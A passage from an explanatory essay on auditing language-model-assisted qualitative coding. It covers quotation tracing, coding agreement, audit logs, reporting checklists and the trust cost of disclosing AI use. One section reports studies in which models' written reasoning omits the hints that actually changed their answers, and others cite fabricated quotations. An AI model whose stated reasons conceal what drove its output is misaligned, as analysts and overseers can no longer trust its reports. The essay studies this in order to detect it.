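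Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may be better suited to low-level work, such as grouping topics, than to interpretation, leaving analysts free to interpret. But in their own test, most of the missing text was lost at this stage. The model could still do this work if ordinary software compared the chunks with the original file and listed whatever was missing. A tool could avoid much of the problem by having software split the transcript into passages and asking the model only for their ID numbers. The model could not then misquote a passage, although it could still leave one out.

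The early versions ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers kept documents short so that the model could reproduce them in full. Newer models may well copy more faithfully, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current tools. But speech can still contain remarks that seem irrelevant until somebody interprets them.

A perfect Jaccard score does not show that the codes are right, because a tool could preserve every word and still file the whole transcript under *miscellaneous*. In its usual form the measure also ignores word order, so it treats "the council rang my daughter" and "my daughter rang the council" as identical. *A Computational Method for Measuring Open Codes in Qualitative Analysis* (2026) tries to measure the codes themselves. It merges the codes of several coders, human or machine, then measures how much of the merged set each coder covers, how far the coder overlaps with others,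 what the coder alone contributes, and how far the coder departs from the rest. Unlike the Jaccard score, these measures can expose excessive or irrelevant codes without assuming that there is one correct answer.

### Agreement with human coders

In an early version of the study, Gao and colleagues also compared MindCoder's codes with their own. Two of them coded six documents by hand, one of each kind, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

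They first ran the tool with its default question, "What are the most valuable insights?" Then they imitated an analyst's revisions by asking a question suited to each document, roughly doubling the number of topic groups, and asking for specific, detailed labels.

| Document | Kappa, default settings | Kappa, revised settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Meeting transcript | 0.60 | 0.82 |
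| Stack Overflow posts | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Email | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Blog | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Quora answers | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The improvement was statistically significant, and the researchers took it as a sign that human involvement can raise the quality of coding. That seems plausible, but no human analyst took part in the revision. The researchers chose the new settings themselves and also supplied the codes used as the standard. For the Stack Overflow posts, the new question was what null pointer exceptions are and what causes them. Someone who knows enough to ask this already knows what the posts are about, whereas Alice may be using the tool to find out.

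Because the researchers changed three settings at once, they could not tell which of them helped. They also had only one document of each kind. The meeting transcript scored well, at 0.82, partly because they had first removed irrelevant text and divided it up by hand, after the poor results in the word-survival test. The score therefore reflects the tool's performance after a person had done the step that is hardest for the tool.

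Apart from the emails, which packed several topics into each unit, agreement was lowest on the material most open to interpretation: the blog, a story set in space, and the Quora answers, which gave different people's views on patience. Low agreement on such texts may mean that the model coded them badly or interpreted them in a different but defensible way. Kappa does not distinguish between these explanations, so its average of 0.60 gives limited support to the claim that MindCoder's results are comparable to human coders'.

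### The users' verdict

In the main user test, twelve people each used both MindCoder and Atlas.ti, an established qualitative analysis program that also offers AI coding. They worked with short texts in 25-minute tasks. The table shows how many participants endorsed each quality in each tool.

| Quality | MindCoder | Atlas.ti |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Meaningful edits | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
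| Efficiency | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Closeness to the data | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If the two tools were equally transparent, a gap of three people in either direction would occur by chance at least a quarter of the time. On a simple count, a clear result would have required at least six people to endorse only MindCoder and nobody to endorse only Atlas.ti. A test of this size could therefore detect only a very large difference, and it does not show whether the tools differ.

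MindCoder did better on the qualities it was designed around and worse on two others that analysts care about. Its visible stages may have given people more to inspect, which takes time. People may also have felt further from the text because the model had grouped it before they had read much of it. Both explanations are guesses, and a replication could easily reverse a gap of two people.

The short tasks make closeness to the data especially hard to judge. Alice might spend weeks with her interviews and remember a speaker's tone when she rereads a passage. Nobody can get to know the data that well in 25 minutes with either tool. The short texts also gave MindCoder an advantage, because its early versions worked well only on texts under about 2,000 words, and an hour-long interview is several times longer.

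### The readers' verdict

Each of the twelve users produced one codebook with each tool, 24 in all. Two outside evaluators rated them all and preferred MindCoder's on all six questions, by margins unlikely to be due to chance (p-values below .01).

The result could still reflect the tastes of the two evaluators. If both happened to like hierarchical reports, having them rate another hundred codebooks would lower the p-value without showing that anyone else shares their preference. The researchers would need more evaluators to show that.

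The exports also looked different, so the evaluators could probably tell which codebooks came from the same tool without being told, and they may have rated the layout as much as the analysis. Rating the layout is partly fair, because MindCoder was supposed to produce codebooks that display their evidence clearly. But it is unclear whether MindCoder improved people's coding or only its presentation.

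To test whether the preference came from the export or the workflow, the researchers could copy the codes from both tools into an identical template and have evaluators rate them again. If the preference disappeared, the advantage would lie in the export, and Atlas.ti could probably match it with a new report format. If the preference remained, the workflow would probably have improved the codes.

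### Why analysts and readers want different evidence

The researchers attribute the split between users and evaluators to their different ideas of trustworthiness. The users, who were analysts, judged a result by whether it was useful to them and whether they could trace it to the data. The evaluators had only the finished codebook and wanted explicit evidence in it.

A user's criterion for usefulness can be quite specific. One user of an early version, a security engineer, had 24,000 entries about software vulnerabilities, of which perhaps 3,000 were high-risk. He said he could be confident in the output if its groups covered as many of the high-risk entries as possible. He already knew what he was looking for, and he recognised good codes when he tried the tool on his own data. Analysts may also trust a tool for only part of the work. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source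 Large Language Models* (2026), users of a tool called ChatQDA valued it for extracting surface-level content but questioned its interpretation and consistency.

A reader can't judge in this way. When Alice sees *keeps the difficulty from the council* in her codebook, she remembers the carers who said "fine" and why she took their card out of the other group. The council officer sees only the six words, and to believe them she needs the definition, the passages and some account of how Alice chose them. She can't open the passages from a PDF if they are only in Alice's software.

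So a tool can satisfy its users and still fail the people who act on their findings. A developer who tests it only with analysts may conclude that traceability is enough and never improve the export. Conversely, the officer could trust an attractive codebook full of quotations even if the analyst had accepted every suggestion without reading it.

The two evaluators could judge only what the codebooks contained. If the model had dropped a third of a transcript in the first step, the remaining passages would still have looked like good evidence for the codes. Someone would need access to the original transcripts, and a reason to check them, to notice the omission.

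## Tracing findings to the data and showing the model's reasons

A tool can show the passages a finding came from and the reason the model gives for producing it. These often appear side by side, and both look like evidence. But ordinary software can check a quotation against the transcript without using the model, whereas the stated reason is more text generated by the same model.

### From a finding back to the passages

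A team can make findings traceable in five steps:

1. Software splits each transcript into passages and numbers them.
2. The model codes each passage, or at least each interview, in a separate request.
3. The model returns each code with a word-for-word quotation and the passage number.
4. Software looks up the quotation in that passage.
5. Software lists every passage that received no code.

Separate requests help because a model given many interviews at once may invent quotations. Jowsey and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft's Copilot entire datasets and asked for a complete thematic analysis in one prompt. For one set of interviews about parenting and mental health, Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, reanalysed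 the same interviews with GPT-4o, one at a time. He found 20 of the model's 273 extracted quotations in the original researchers' paper, so at least those were not invented. He also used a different model and split the analysis into stages, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separate requests contributed. Separate requests also prevent the model from connecting passages, such as one where a carer says "fine" and another where the same carer describes giving up in tears.

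The prompt has to require exact quotations. In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, an interview study of cancer patients, the first prompt allowed the models to paraphrase. This made quotations hard to verify, so the researchers changed the prompt.

Even then, models tidy up speech. In *From Transcripts to Themes*, Bakharia, Shibani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract quotations from 20 student focus groups. Exact matching failed for 8.3% of GPT-4's quotations and 7.7% of Claude's, mostly because the models had changed punctuation or dropped fillers such as "like". *TimeStampEval* (2025) adds that models turn "will not" into "won't", and that transcription software breaks sentences in odd places.

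Many teams therefore use fuzzy matching, which accepts near matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether research papers are new, scores the similarity of two texts as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both. If a carer said "you don't like to make a fuss" and the model drops "don't", six words match and the two versions have 13 words between them, so the similarity is 12/13, or 92%. A seven-word quotation that loses a harmless "um" gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. It is safer for the software to ignore only capitals and punctuation and show a person every other difference. Once it has found the passage, it can also print the transcript's own words in place of the model's version. When OpenNovelty finds no match, it automatically withdraws the judgment that relied on the quotation. A coding tool could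 similarly hold back a code until someone has looked at it.

The list of uncoded passages should also come from software. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), a coder asked an AI tool, "Does this cover the entire transcript?" The tool responded with a "Transcript Coverage Audit" that matched paragraphs to codes and flagged gaps. The audit may have been right, but the coder's only evidence was the model's own output. If passages are numbered and the codes refer to 47 of an interview's 60 passages, software can list the other 13. This would reveal the kind of loss that MindCoder's links could not.

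The same subtraction works at higher levels of the analysis. When Bakharia and colleagues asked each model to merge similar themes, about a third of the themes disappeared, so they used a clustering algorithm instead. A tool can run this check only if it stores each level separately. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) criticises systems that produce themes without an explicit codebook, because they leave an auditor no codes to trace.

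### Two tools that keep the links

*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that runs this kind of analysis in Google Sheets. The tool puts each passage in its own row, sends the rows to the model one by one, and keeps the prompt. It writes each answer beside the passage, so a colleague who doubts a code can read across the row and compare the two.

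The researchers tried QualAnalyzer on student essays, where two runs of GPT-5.2 gave very similar scores, and on 23 interviews about the reuse of research data. GPT-5.2 checked whether each interview mentioned each of three topics, counted the mentions and quoted them. Two runs gave the same yes-or-no answers throughout. Their counts matched in 83–87% of the interviews and never differed by more than one.

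However, the model counted far more mentions than the published human codebook. It found 43 or 44 mentions of ethics review boards in 23 interviews, while the codebook recorded 33 in 30 interviews. Lu and colleagues did not establish which count was right, but someone could, because the quoted passages are next to the counts. They also report that the model and the codebook found similar numbers of interviews that mentioned each topic, such as 21 and 22 for review boards. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because those numbers are 91% of the model's interviews and 73% of the codebook's, and the totals don't show whether the two agreed about the same interviews.

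The interviews did not test passage-by-passage coding either, because each row held a whole transcript. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rows this long bring back the problems of long inputs, and that codes which depend on several passages don't fit the row-by-row method. They also warn that the tool can produce a complete record that nobody reads.

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, use the model only for the interpretive work. It writes the codes, the themes and a justification for each code, while ordinary software records which passage led to which code and theme. Jeldtoft and Yousef analysed Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s using Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a local machine, so the interviews need not go to an outside company. Each passage contained two questions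 with their answers, which gave the model some context without making the input too long.

The model first proposes a set of themes based on 12 randomly chosen codes. It then puts each remaining code under an existing theme or in a pool of leftovers. Whenever the pool reaches 20 codes, the model processes 12 more and may add themes. Codes that never fit a theme stay in the pool, where an analyst can find them.

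On 291 passages from five interviews, this method produced 10 themes, while a human analyst produced 19. The model's largest theme held 148 codes and the analyst's largest held 54. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that the early themes absorbed later codes. One theme, *Struggles in Education*, included the code *limited access to child healthcare*. An analyst can trace that code to its passage and move the code to another theme, but the links did not prevent the mistake. Two experts rated how well the codes covered the meaning of five passages, giving the model 3.40 out of 5 and the human coders 3.13, but nobody independently rated the themes.

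### When every quotation is genuine

Suppose a tool files this quotation under the code *keeps the difficulty from the council*: "They rang to ask how it went and I said fine." Software finds it word for word in interview 9, but the carer went on, "because it was, it only took me ten minutes." In context, the quotation is evidence against the code. Quotation matching will miss the error, and so will a reader who sees only the extract. Someone has to read the whole passage to catch it, so the link should open the passage with the quotation highlighted.

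Partial support seems to be more common than complete mismatch. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, a blinded comparison with human analysts, 1.2% of the segments did not support the model's code under a strict definition of error. The error rate was 12.4% when partial matches also counted as errors.

The problem grows when a claim contains several details. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to support each claim with an exact quotation from medical guidelines. A separate model, which agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases, judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In one example,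 Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation included only the recommendation for aspirin, not when to start.

Most of the missing evidence was in the text the models had read. When the judge searched the same guideline sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually quoted too little rather than made something up. Telling models to support every point of a claim helped most of them, to varying degrees.

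Themes often combine several claims. For example, the theme *Carers absorb the burden of the service and the council does not see it* makes two claims, and the quote "I do the form at night once Mum's asleep" supports only the first. A tool could require at least one supporting passage for each claim in a theme.

A theme can also leave out contrary evidence even when all its quotations are genuine. Suppose the four carers who found the online form easier than the phone line made six remarks saying so, and none appears under the theme *the online form is harder than the phone line*. The coverage report will list those remarks if the model left them uncoded, but it will count them as covered if the model coded them as *using the form at home* and filed them under another theme.

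To catch that, the model has to reread every passage and mark it as for the theme, against it or neither. A person then reads all the passages marked "against" and a sample of those marked "neither", since the model may overlook the same remark twice. But if the six remarks are among 1,000 passages marked "neither", a random sample of 100 will miss all six about half the time. Searching for words such as "easier" and "quicker" as well would take little extra work.

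### What a model writes about its own output

Many tools also show the model's comments on its own work. A rationale is the reason it gives for an output, such as "the speaker hides her difficulty to avoid seeming ungrateful". In a self-critique, the model checks its draft for faults and often then revises it. A confidence label, such as "high" or "90%", is the model's estimate of the chance that its output is right.

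A model's rationale may point the analyst to a reading she hadn't considered, and its self-critique may turn up a real mistake. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts such uses but argues that a plausible reason does not show what produced a decision.

A reason can also sound good without fitting the passage. The experts in Jeldtoft and Yousef's study rated the model's justifications 3.80 out of 5 and the human coders' 2.73, again on only five passages. In another example from the paper, the model coded a former brewery worker's memories as *positive life experience* and cited "a happy family" as part of the justification. The interview excerpt mentions a wonderful life and an apartment, but no happy family. Anyone can spot this error by comparing the justification with the excerpt, but it is much harder to spot a reason that fits the passage and had little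 to do with the model's choice.

### Whether stated reasons reflect what drove the output

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what actually led to the output. To test this, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Young extended, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

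Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 answers that had followed a hint and searched each one for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

Searching for words is a crude method because it can flag output that mentions a professor but doesn't disclose that the professor's view influenced the model, and it can miss a disclosure that uses other words.

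Analysts can easily put hints in a prompt by accident. If the researcher's prompt mentions that carers often hide problems from the council, the model may find concealment throughout the interviews and justify each code by pointing to the passage. These experiments did not involve interview coding, so they don't show how often that would happen. But she could not rule it out by reading the rationales, because a rationale can omit the prompt's influence without any sign that something is missing.

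Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The observers were also language models.

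Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer produced about nine-tenths of this gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible explanation, and only a little from having the model explain its own answer. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car when staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

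Mayne and colleagues object to tests with planted hints because newer models are misled by the hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Their own test avoids that problem, but it mostly used structured records, such as a patient's age and symptoms. The average gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The gain for interview coding could fall within or outside that range.

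*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people and made them more confident. That confidence is welcome when the explanation is accurate, but Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without showing it.

### Checks that do not rely on the model's word

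An analyst can find out a good deal about what affects the output by changing the input and watching what happens.

The simplest check is to repeat the run. If a code appears in one run and disappears in the next, she should not build a theme on it. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Jeldtoft and Yousef set their model to minimise random variation, so a plain repeat would agree almost by design. Starting again from a different random draw of 12 codes would be more informative in their workflow. If *Struggles in Education* appeared in only one of five draws, it would depend largely on which codes happened to be drawn. A stable answer can also be wrong. Both of QualAnalyzer's runs included extra mentions of review boards that may have been wrong.

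She can also reword the prompt and read the passages whose codes change. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model's precision, the share of its labels that were correct, ranged from 10% to 87% depending on the prompt and the code. In the carers study, the researcher could replace "hides difficulty from the council" with "tells the council less than she tells the interviewer". She should also try a version that does not mention what she expects to find.

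To test whether the cited words mattered, she can remove them and run the analysis again. Suppose the model codes a passage as *reluctance to complain* and cites the words "you don't like to make a fuss". If it assigns the same code without those words, they were not necessary to its decision, even though it gave them as its reason.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models make the edits themselves. Each model labelled a text, made the smallest change it expected to reverse its label, and then labelled the edited version. Among ten models from two older families, the share of edits that reversed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking for a rationale before the edit made the explanations look more sensible, because the models concentrated more on words that people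 considered important, but it also made them worse at predicting the models' behaviour, because the edits reversed the label less often.

Removal tests need a comparison, because models can react to trivial changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that deleting a comma can change an output. The analyst should therefore also check whether removing an unrelated passage of similar length has the same effect. To test a theme, she has to remove all the linked passages together, since a well-supported theme should still appear when only one is removed. If the theme still appears without any of its cited passages, the model may have taken it from the prompt, from passages it did not cite, or from general ideas about carers.

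Confidence labels are the easiest of the model's comments to check, as long as someone can establish the right answers. For example, if a tool gives each of 400 codes a confidence label, a researcher can check all the codes without seeing the labels.

| Confidence label | Codes checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Medium | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Low | 20 | 9 | 45% |

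The labels are informative, because errors become more common as confidence falls. But 24 of the 45 errors are in the high-confidence group, so a reviewer who read only the other two groups would check 100 codes and miss more than half of the errors. If "high" means at least 95% certain, the model is also overconfident. The 45% figure is rough because it is based on only 20 codes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 68%. The team would have to count again after changing the model or moving to different material.

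### What a reader may believe

A matched quotation gives the council officer good evidence that a carer said those words. If someone has also read the quotation in context, she can believe it is relevant to the theme. A coverage report and a search for contrary passages give her some reason to think the analyst did not just pick convenient remarks. She still relies on the researcher's judgment about whether the theme is a good interpretation of the interviews.

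An analyst can check the model's rationale for a code against the passage, as she would anyone else's argument, but the rationale doesn't show how the model arrived at the code. A self-critique gives her possible faults to look into, though a short list doesn't mean there are few faults. She should ignore a confidence label until someone has measured the error rate on similar material, and then go by that rate.

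## Recording and disclosing how AI was used

Matching quotations, repeating runs and searching for contrary passages give readers little reason for confidence unless the analyst records these checks. The auditor Guba described had to examine the researcher's notes and decisions. When a model takes part in the analysis, the auditor also needs to know which model was used, what instructions it received and what it returned, because the final codebook contains only what remained after the researcher's edits.

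### What the audit trail must hold

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with several dated versions, so it identifies very little. The same model can also behave differently on a website and through an API, which lets other software call it, partly because providers may add instructions that users don't see. If the model has persistent memory, earlier conversations can affect later ones. For example, if a researcher tells a chatbot that carers hide their problems, that idea may appear in the codes it generates the next day.

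The log therefore needs to include the exact version, the date, the means of access, the settings and the full prompt. It also needs to include the raw output, each human edit with its reason, and the name of whoever approved the result. Everything in the following entry from the carers study is invented, including the model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 0412, 14 October 2026, 10:42 |
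| Task | Code interview 9, passage 31 |
| Model | examplemodel-2026-08-20, through the provider's API |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2; one run; separate request; memory and web search off |
| Prompt | Coding prompt, version 4 (full text on file); no system instructions added |
| Input | "They rang to ask how it went and I said fine, because it was, it only took me ten minutes." |
| Raw output | Code: *keeps the difficulty from the council*. Quotation: "They rang to ask how it went and I said fine" |
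| Automatic check | Quotation matches passage 31 |
| Human edit | New code: *found the form easy* |
| Reason | The rest of the sentence says she had no trouble |
| Editor | R. Patel, researcher, 15 October; read the whole passage |
| Approver | M. Jones, project lead, 20 October; read 40 of 1,200 entries, including this one |

Without the raw output, nobody could work out the override rate or see that the model had misread this carer. The last row names Jones as the approver and gives the extent of her approval, because she has seen only 40 of the entries she approved.

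The prompt is the fourth version, so the team should keep the first three. The explanatory notes to *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, ask researchers to document how they refined their prompts and whether they did so in response to interim results. Without this record, a researcher could try ten prompts, keep the one that finds the most concealment, and truthfully report it as the exact prompt she used.

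Agents make disclosure harder because they plan their own steps and may write dozens of prompts that no person sees. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that printing them all may be impractical and suggest sharing source code, configuration files or a structured description instead. That may be enough for a published paper, but an auditor who wants to know why a passage received a particular code still needs the prompt that produced it. The software should therefore save every prompt during the analysis.

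### Why a repeat run may give a different answer

The auditor may get a different code even if she sends the same passage and prompt to the same model, because models usually pick each next word partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, but Feuerriegel and colleagues note that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of differences in how the hardware does the calculations. Some newer models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

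The model may also have changed. Commercial developers do not have to disclose every update and can withdraw a model without notice, so an auditor may later find that the log accurately describes a model nobody can run any more. A researcher who uses an open-weight model and keeps a copy of its files avoids undisclosed updates and withdrawal, though the outputs may still vary with hardware.

She can prepare for this by running the analysis several times at the outset and saving every result. If five runs assign the same code to 1,100 of 1,200 passages, the auditor knows how stable the coding was and which 100 passages to look at, without needing access to the model. The auditor can also trace how the saved output led to the final themes, because people did that work. This is close to what Guba meant by trackable variance. Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *The use and methodological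 reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, similarly argue that technical details help others reproduce the computation, but that others shouldn't be expected to reproduce the interpretation.

### How the reporting rules compare

A log can contain thousands of entries, and reporting rules determine how much of it readers see. Three sets of rules are relevant to this kind of work, each written for a different field.

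GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science, came out of a Delphi process, in which experts judge proposed items over several rounds. In the last round, 80 experts voted on 22 items, and the 14 that won more than two-thirds of the votes became the checklist. All 80 voted to include the exact model version and 79 the exact prompts, but only 29 voted for the rationale for the prompts. Transcripts of conversations with the model got 53 votes, one short of the threshold. The rationale and the transcripts are now optional. Several experts said informally that they had voted against items that applied only to some kinds of study, even when they thought them important. For interview research, the rationale and the model transcripts are probably worth including.

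For qualitative research, COREQ+LLM extends COREQ, a 32-item checklist from 2007 for studies based on interviews and focus groups. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues) reports that only one of those items, on the software used to manage the data, applies to language models. The project team ran a Delphi process with 141 experts and planned to publish the new checklist in December 2025. In June 2026, Kempny and colleagues, who include members of that team, still called it "proposed", and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026. The abstract *COREQ+LLM* lists only the topics the checklist will cover.

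RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) covers the use of AI in evidence reviews, which combine the results of many studies. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research and co-leads the initiative, describes three RAISE papers from June 2025: one with recommendations for each role in the field, one on building and evaluating tools, and one on choosing and using them. Flemyng et al. (2025), a joint statement for people who write reviews for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, explains how RAISE applies to them and instructs them to follow its latest version. A guide from the software vendor Nested Knowledge, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, already refers to a version from April 2026.

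| Subject | GUIDE-LLM | COREQ+LLM (topics so far) | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, size, exact version, date of access | Model access | Name, version, date of use |
| Settings | Means of access, settings, memory, customisation | Parameters; context across sessions | Any modifications |
| Prompts | Exact wording and system instructions | Prompting strategies and how they changed | Public where possible and practical |
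| People | Degree of automation; who checked the output and how | Operators' role and qualifications; interaction with the model | Steps taken to verify the output |
| Researcher's own position | No item | Reflexivity | Not listed |
| Reason for using AI | Optional, for the choice of model | Role of the model in the analysis | Required, with evidence that the tool is sound |
| Limitations and bias | Optional | Bias mitigation | Required, with the possible effect of each limitation |
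| Interests | Funding and ties to companies with a stake in AI | Not listed | Authors' interests in the tool, and its funding |

The joint statement has the clearest rule about when to report. Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is. They generally needn't declare help with spelling, grammar or the structure of the manuscript. In the carers study, the rule would not cover software that only numbers the passages, but it would cover every code the model proposed, including those the researcher rejected, since a rejected suggestion may still have influenced her.

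The joint statement is also the strictest about justification, because it requires review authors to show that the tool is suitable for their particular review. Flemyng and co-authors give the example of rapid reviews, where AI might help. One person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and a model could act as a second screener. Review authors should explain such plans in the protocol, before they have results, and the statement includes a fill-in paragraph for this. An early plan makes it easier to notice when someone changed the prompt after seeing the output. Researchers who use GUIDE-LLM submit the completed checklist with the finished manuscript, as *How to use GUIDE-LLM* explains.

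Neither GUIDE-LLM nor the joint statement requires a list of individual edits with reasons. GUIDE-LLM comes closer, because its notes include questions about whether reviewers worked independently or only approved the output afterwards, and whether they saw all of it or a sample. Honest answers would distinguish an analyst who reads every transcript from one who skims the themes and approves them.

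### What published studies report

Kempny and colleagues examined 75 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and May 2025, that used a language model for qualitative research. They counted how many reported the details others would need to assess the model's role.

| What the study reported | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| At least some of the prompt text | 46 |
| Prompting in general terms only | 19 |
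| Nothing about prompts | 10 |
| Temperature | 13 |
| Context length (how much text the model can process at once) | 12 |
| Top-p (a limit on which next words the model considers) | 4 |
| No settings at all | 56 |
| No information on how researchers accessed the model | 34 |

Kempny and colleagues think the researchers in many of the 34 studies used an ordinary chat website. These websites usually don't show the temperature, so those researchers could not have reported it. They could still have given the date and said they used the website.

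Two of the more favourable findings are weaker than they look. Kempny and colleagues write that nearly all studies specified the model version, but their overview lists at least five only as "ChatGPT" and gives a dated version, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, for only four. They also report that 97% of studies included human verification, but the matching count of 73 studies appears in their table of ethical topics, under the need for human oversight. Some of these studies may therefore have discussed checking without doing much of it.

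The team behind the review is also developing COREQ+LLM, which it recommends as the remedy, but anyone can check its counts against the published studies. All 75 studies came out before GUIDE-LLM and the joint statement, and reporting may have improved since. The review included only studies that mentioned a language model, so its figures leave out any that used one without saying so.

### The analyst's reason to stay silent

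Researchers who disclose their use of AI may lose trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied this effect in *The transparency dilemma*, a 2025 paper based on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way.

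Trust still fell when the disclosure used softer wording, saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. Many analysts would write roughly the same thing in a footnote, and readers have no way to check it. Including error rates or a log might reduce the loss of trust, but these results do not show whether it would.

Trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use. Even so, an analyst who cares only about her reputation can be better off staying silent. For example, if disclosure would lower trust in her by 4 points and exposure would lower it by 6, she would lose less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. For interview coding, the chance is probably much lower, because few people outside the team see how the codes were produced. A routine audit would raise the chance, since she would have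 to explain why she had no log.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) examines why the penalty occurs. In one experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated. The analysis suggests that people saw using ChatGPT for this as unusual, and therefore thought the director less committed to his job and less authentic. If so, the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal. It may also be smaller for coding interview transcripts than for dismissing someone, where a personal touch matters more.

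The same article contains a good example of incomplete reporting. Schilke and Reimann had a language model score the written answers that 76 people each gave to three questions. They reviewed the scores themselves and used them as data. They posted the keyword list, data and analysis code online, but their description of the method identifies the model only as "ChatGPT", with a 2023 reference to OpenAI, which doesn't tell readers which version scored the answers.

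Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. They showed people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed disclosure that described the steps involving AI, confirmed that editors had overseen the work and gave a contact for reporting errors. Trust and subscriptions were about the same with the one-line disclosure as with none, but lower with the detailed one. Readers checked the sources most often after the detailed disclosure and least often when there was none.

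If transparency is meant to let someone detect a weak finding, the extra checking is a success, even though it came with lower trust. The dismissal experiment does not show whether readers became better judges, because everyone read the same notice. To test that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the work as well as the disclosure, and see whether trust falls more for the bad work.

The news study also suggests a way to limit the loss of trust. About two-thirds of the participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to open the details. The carers report could have one sentence on AI use in its summary, a page on methods in the appendix, and the log in an archive for auditors. This protects the analyst's reputation a little, but fewer readers will do the checking that a detailed disclosure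 prompted.

Organisations can change the incentive by requiring everyone to disclose AI use, so that an analyst who does so no longer stands out. Schilke and Reimann, in an article published by the University of Arizona, say there is no consensus on whether disclosure should be voluntary or mandatory. Without audits, a mandatory rule could leave honest analysts worse off, because they would bear the penalty for disclosing while others ignored the rule.

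### Keeping records that people will use

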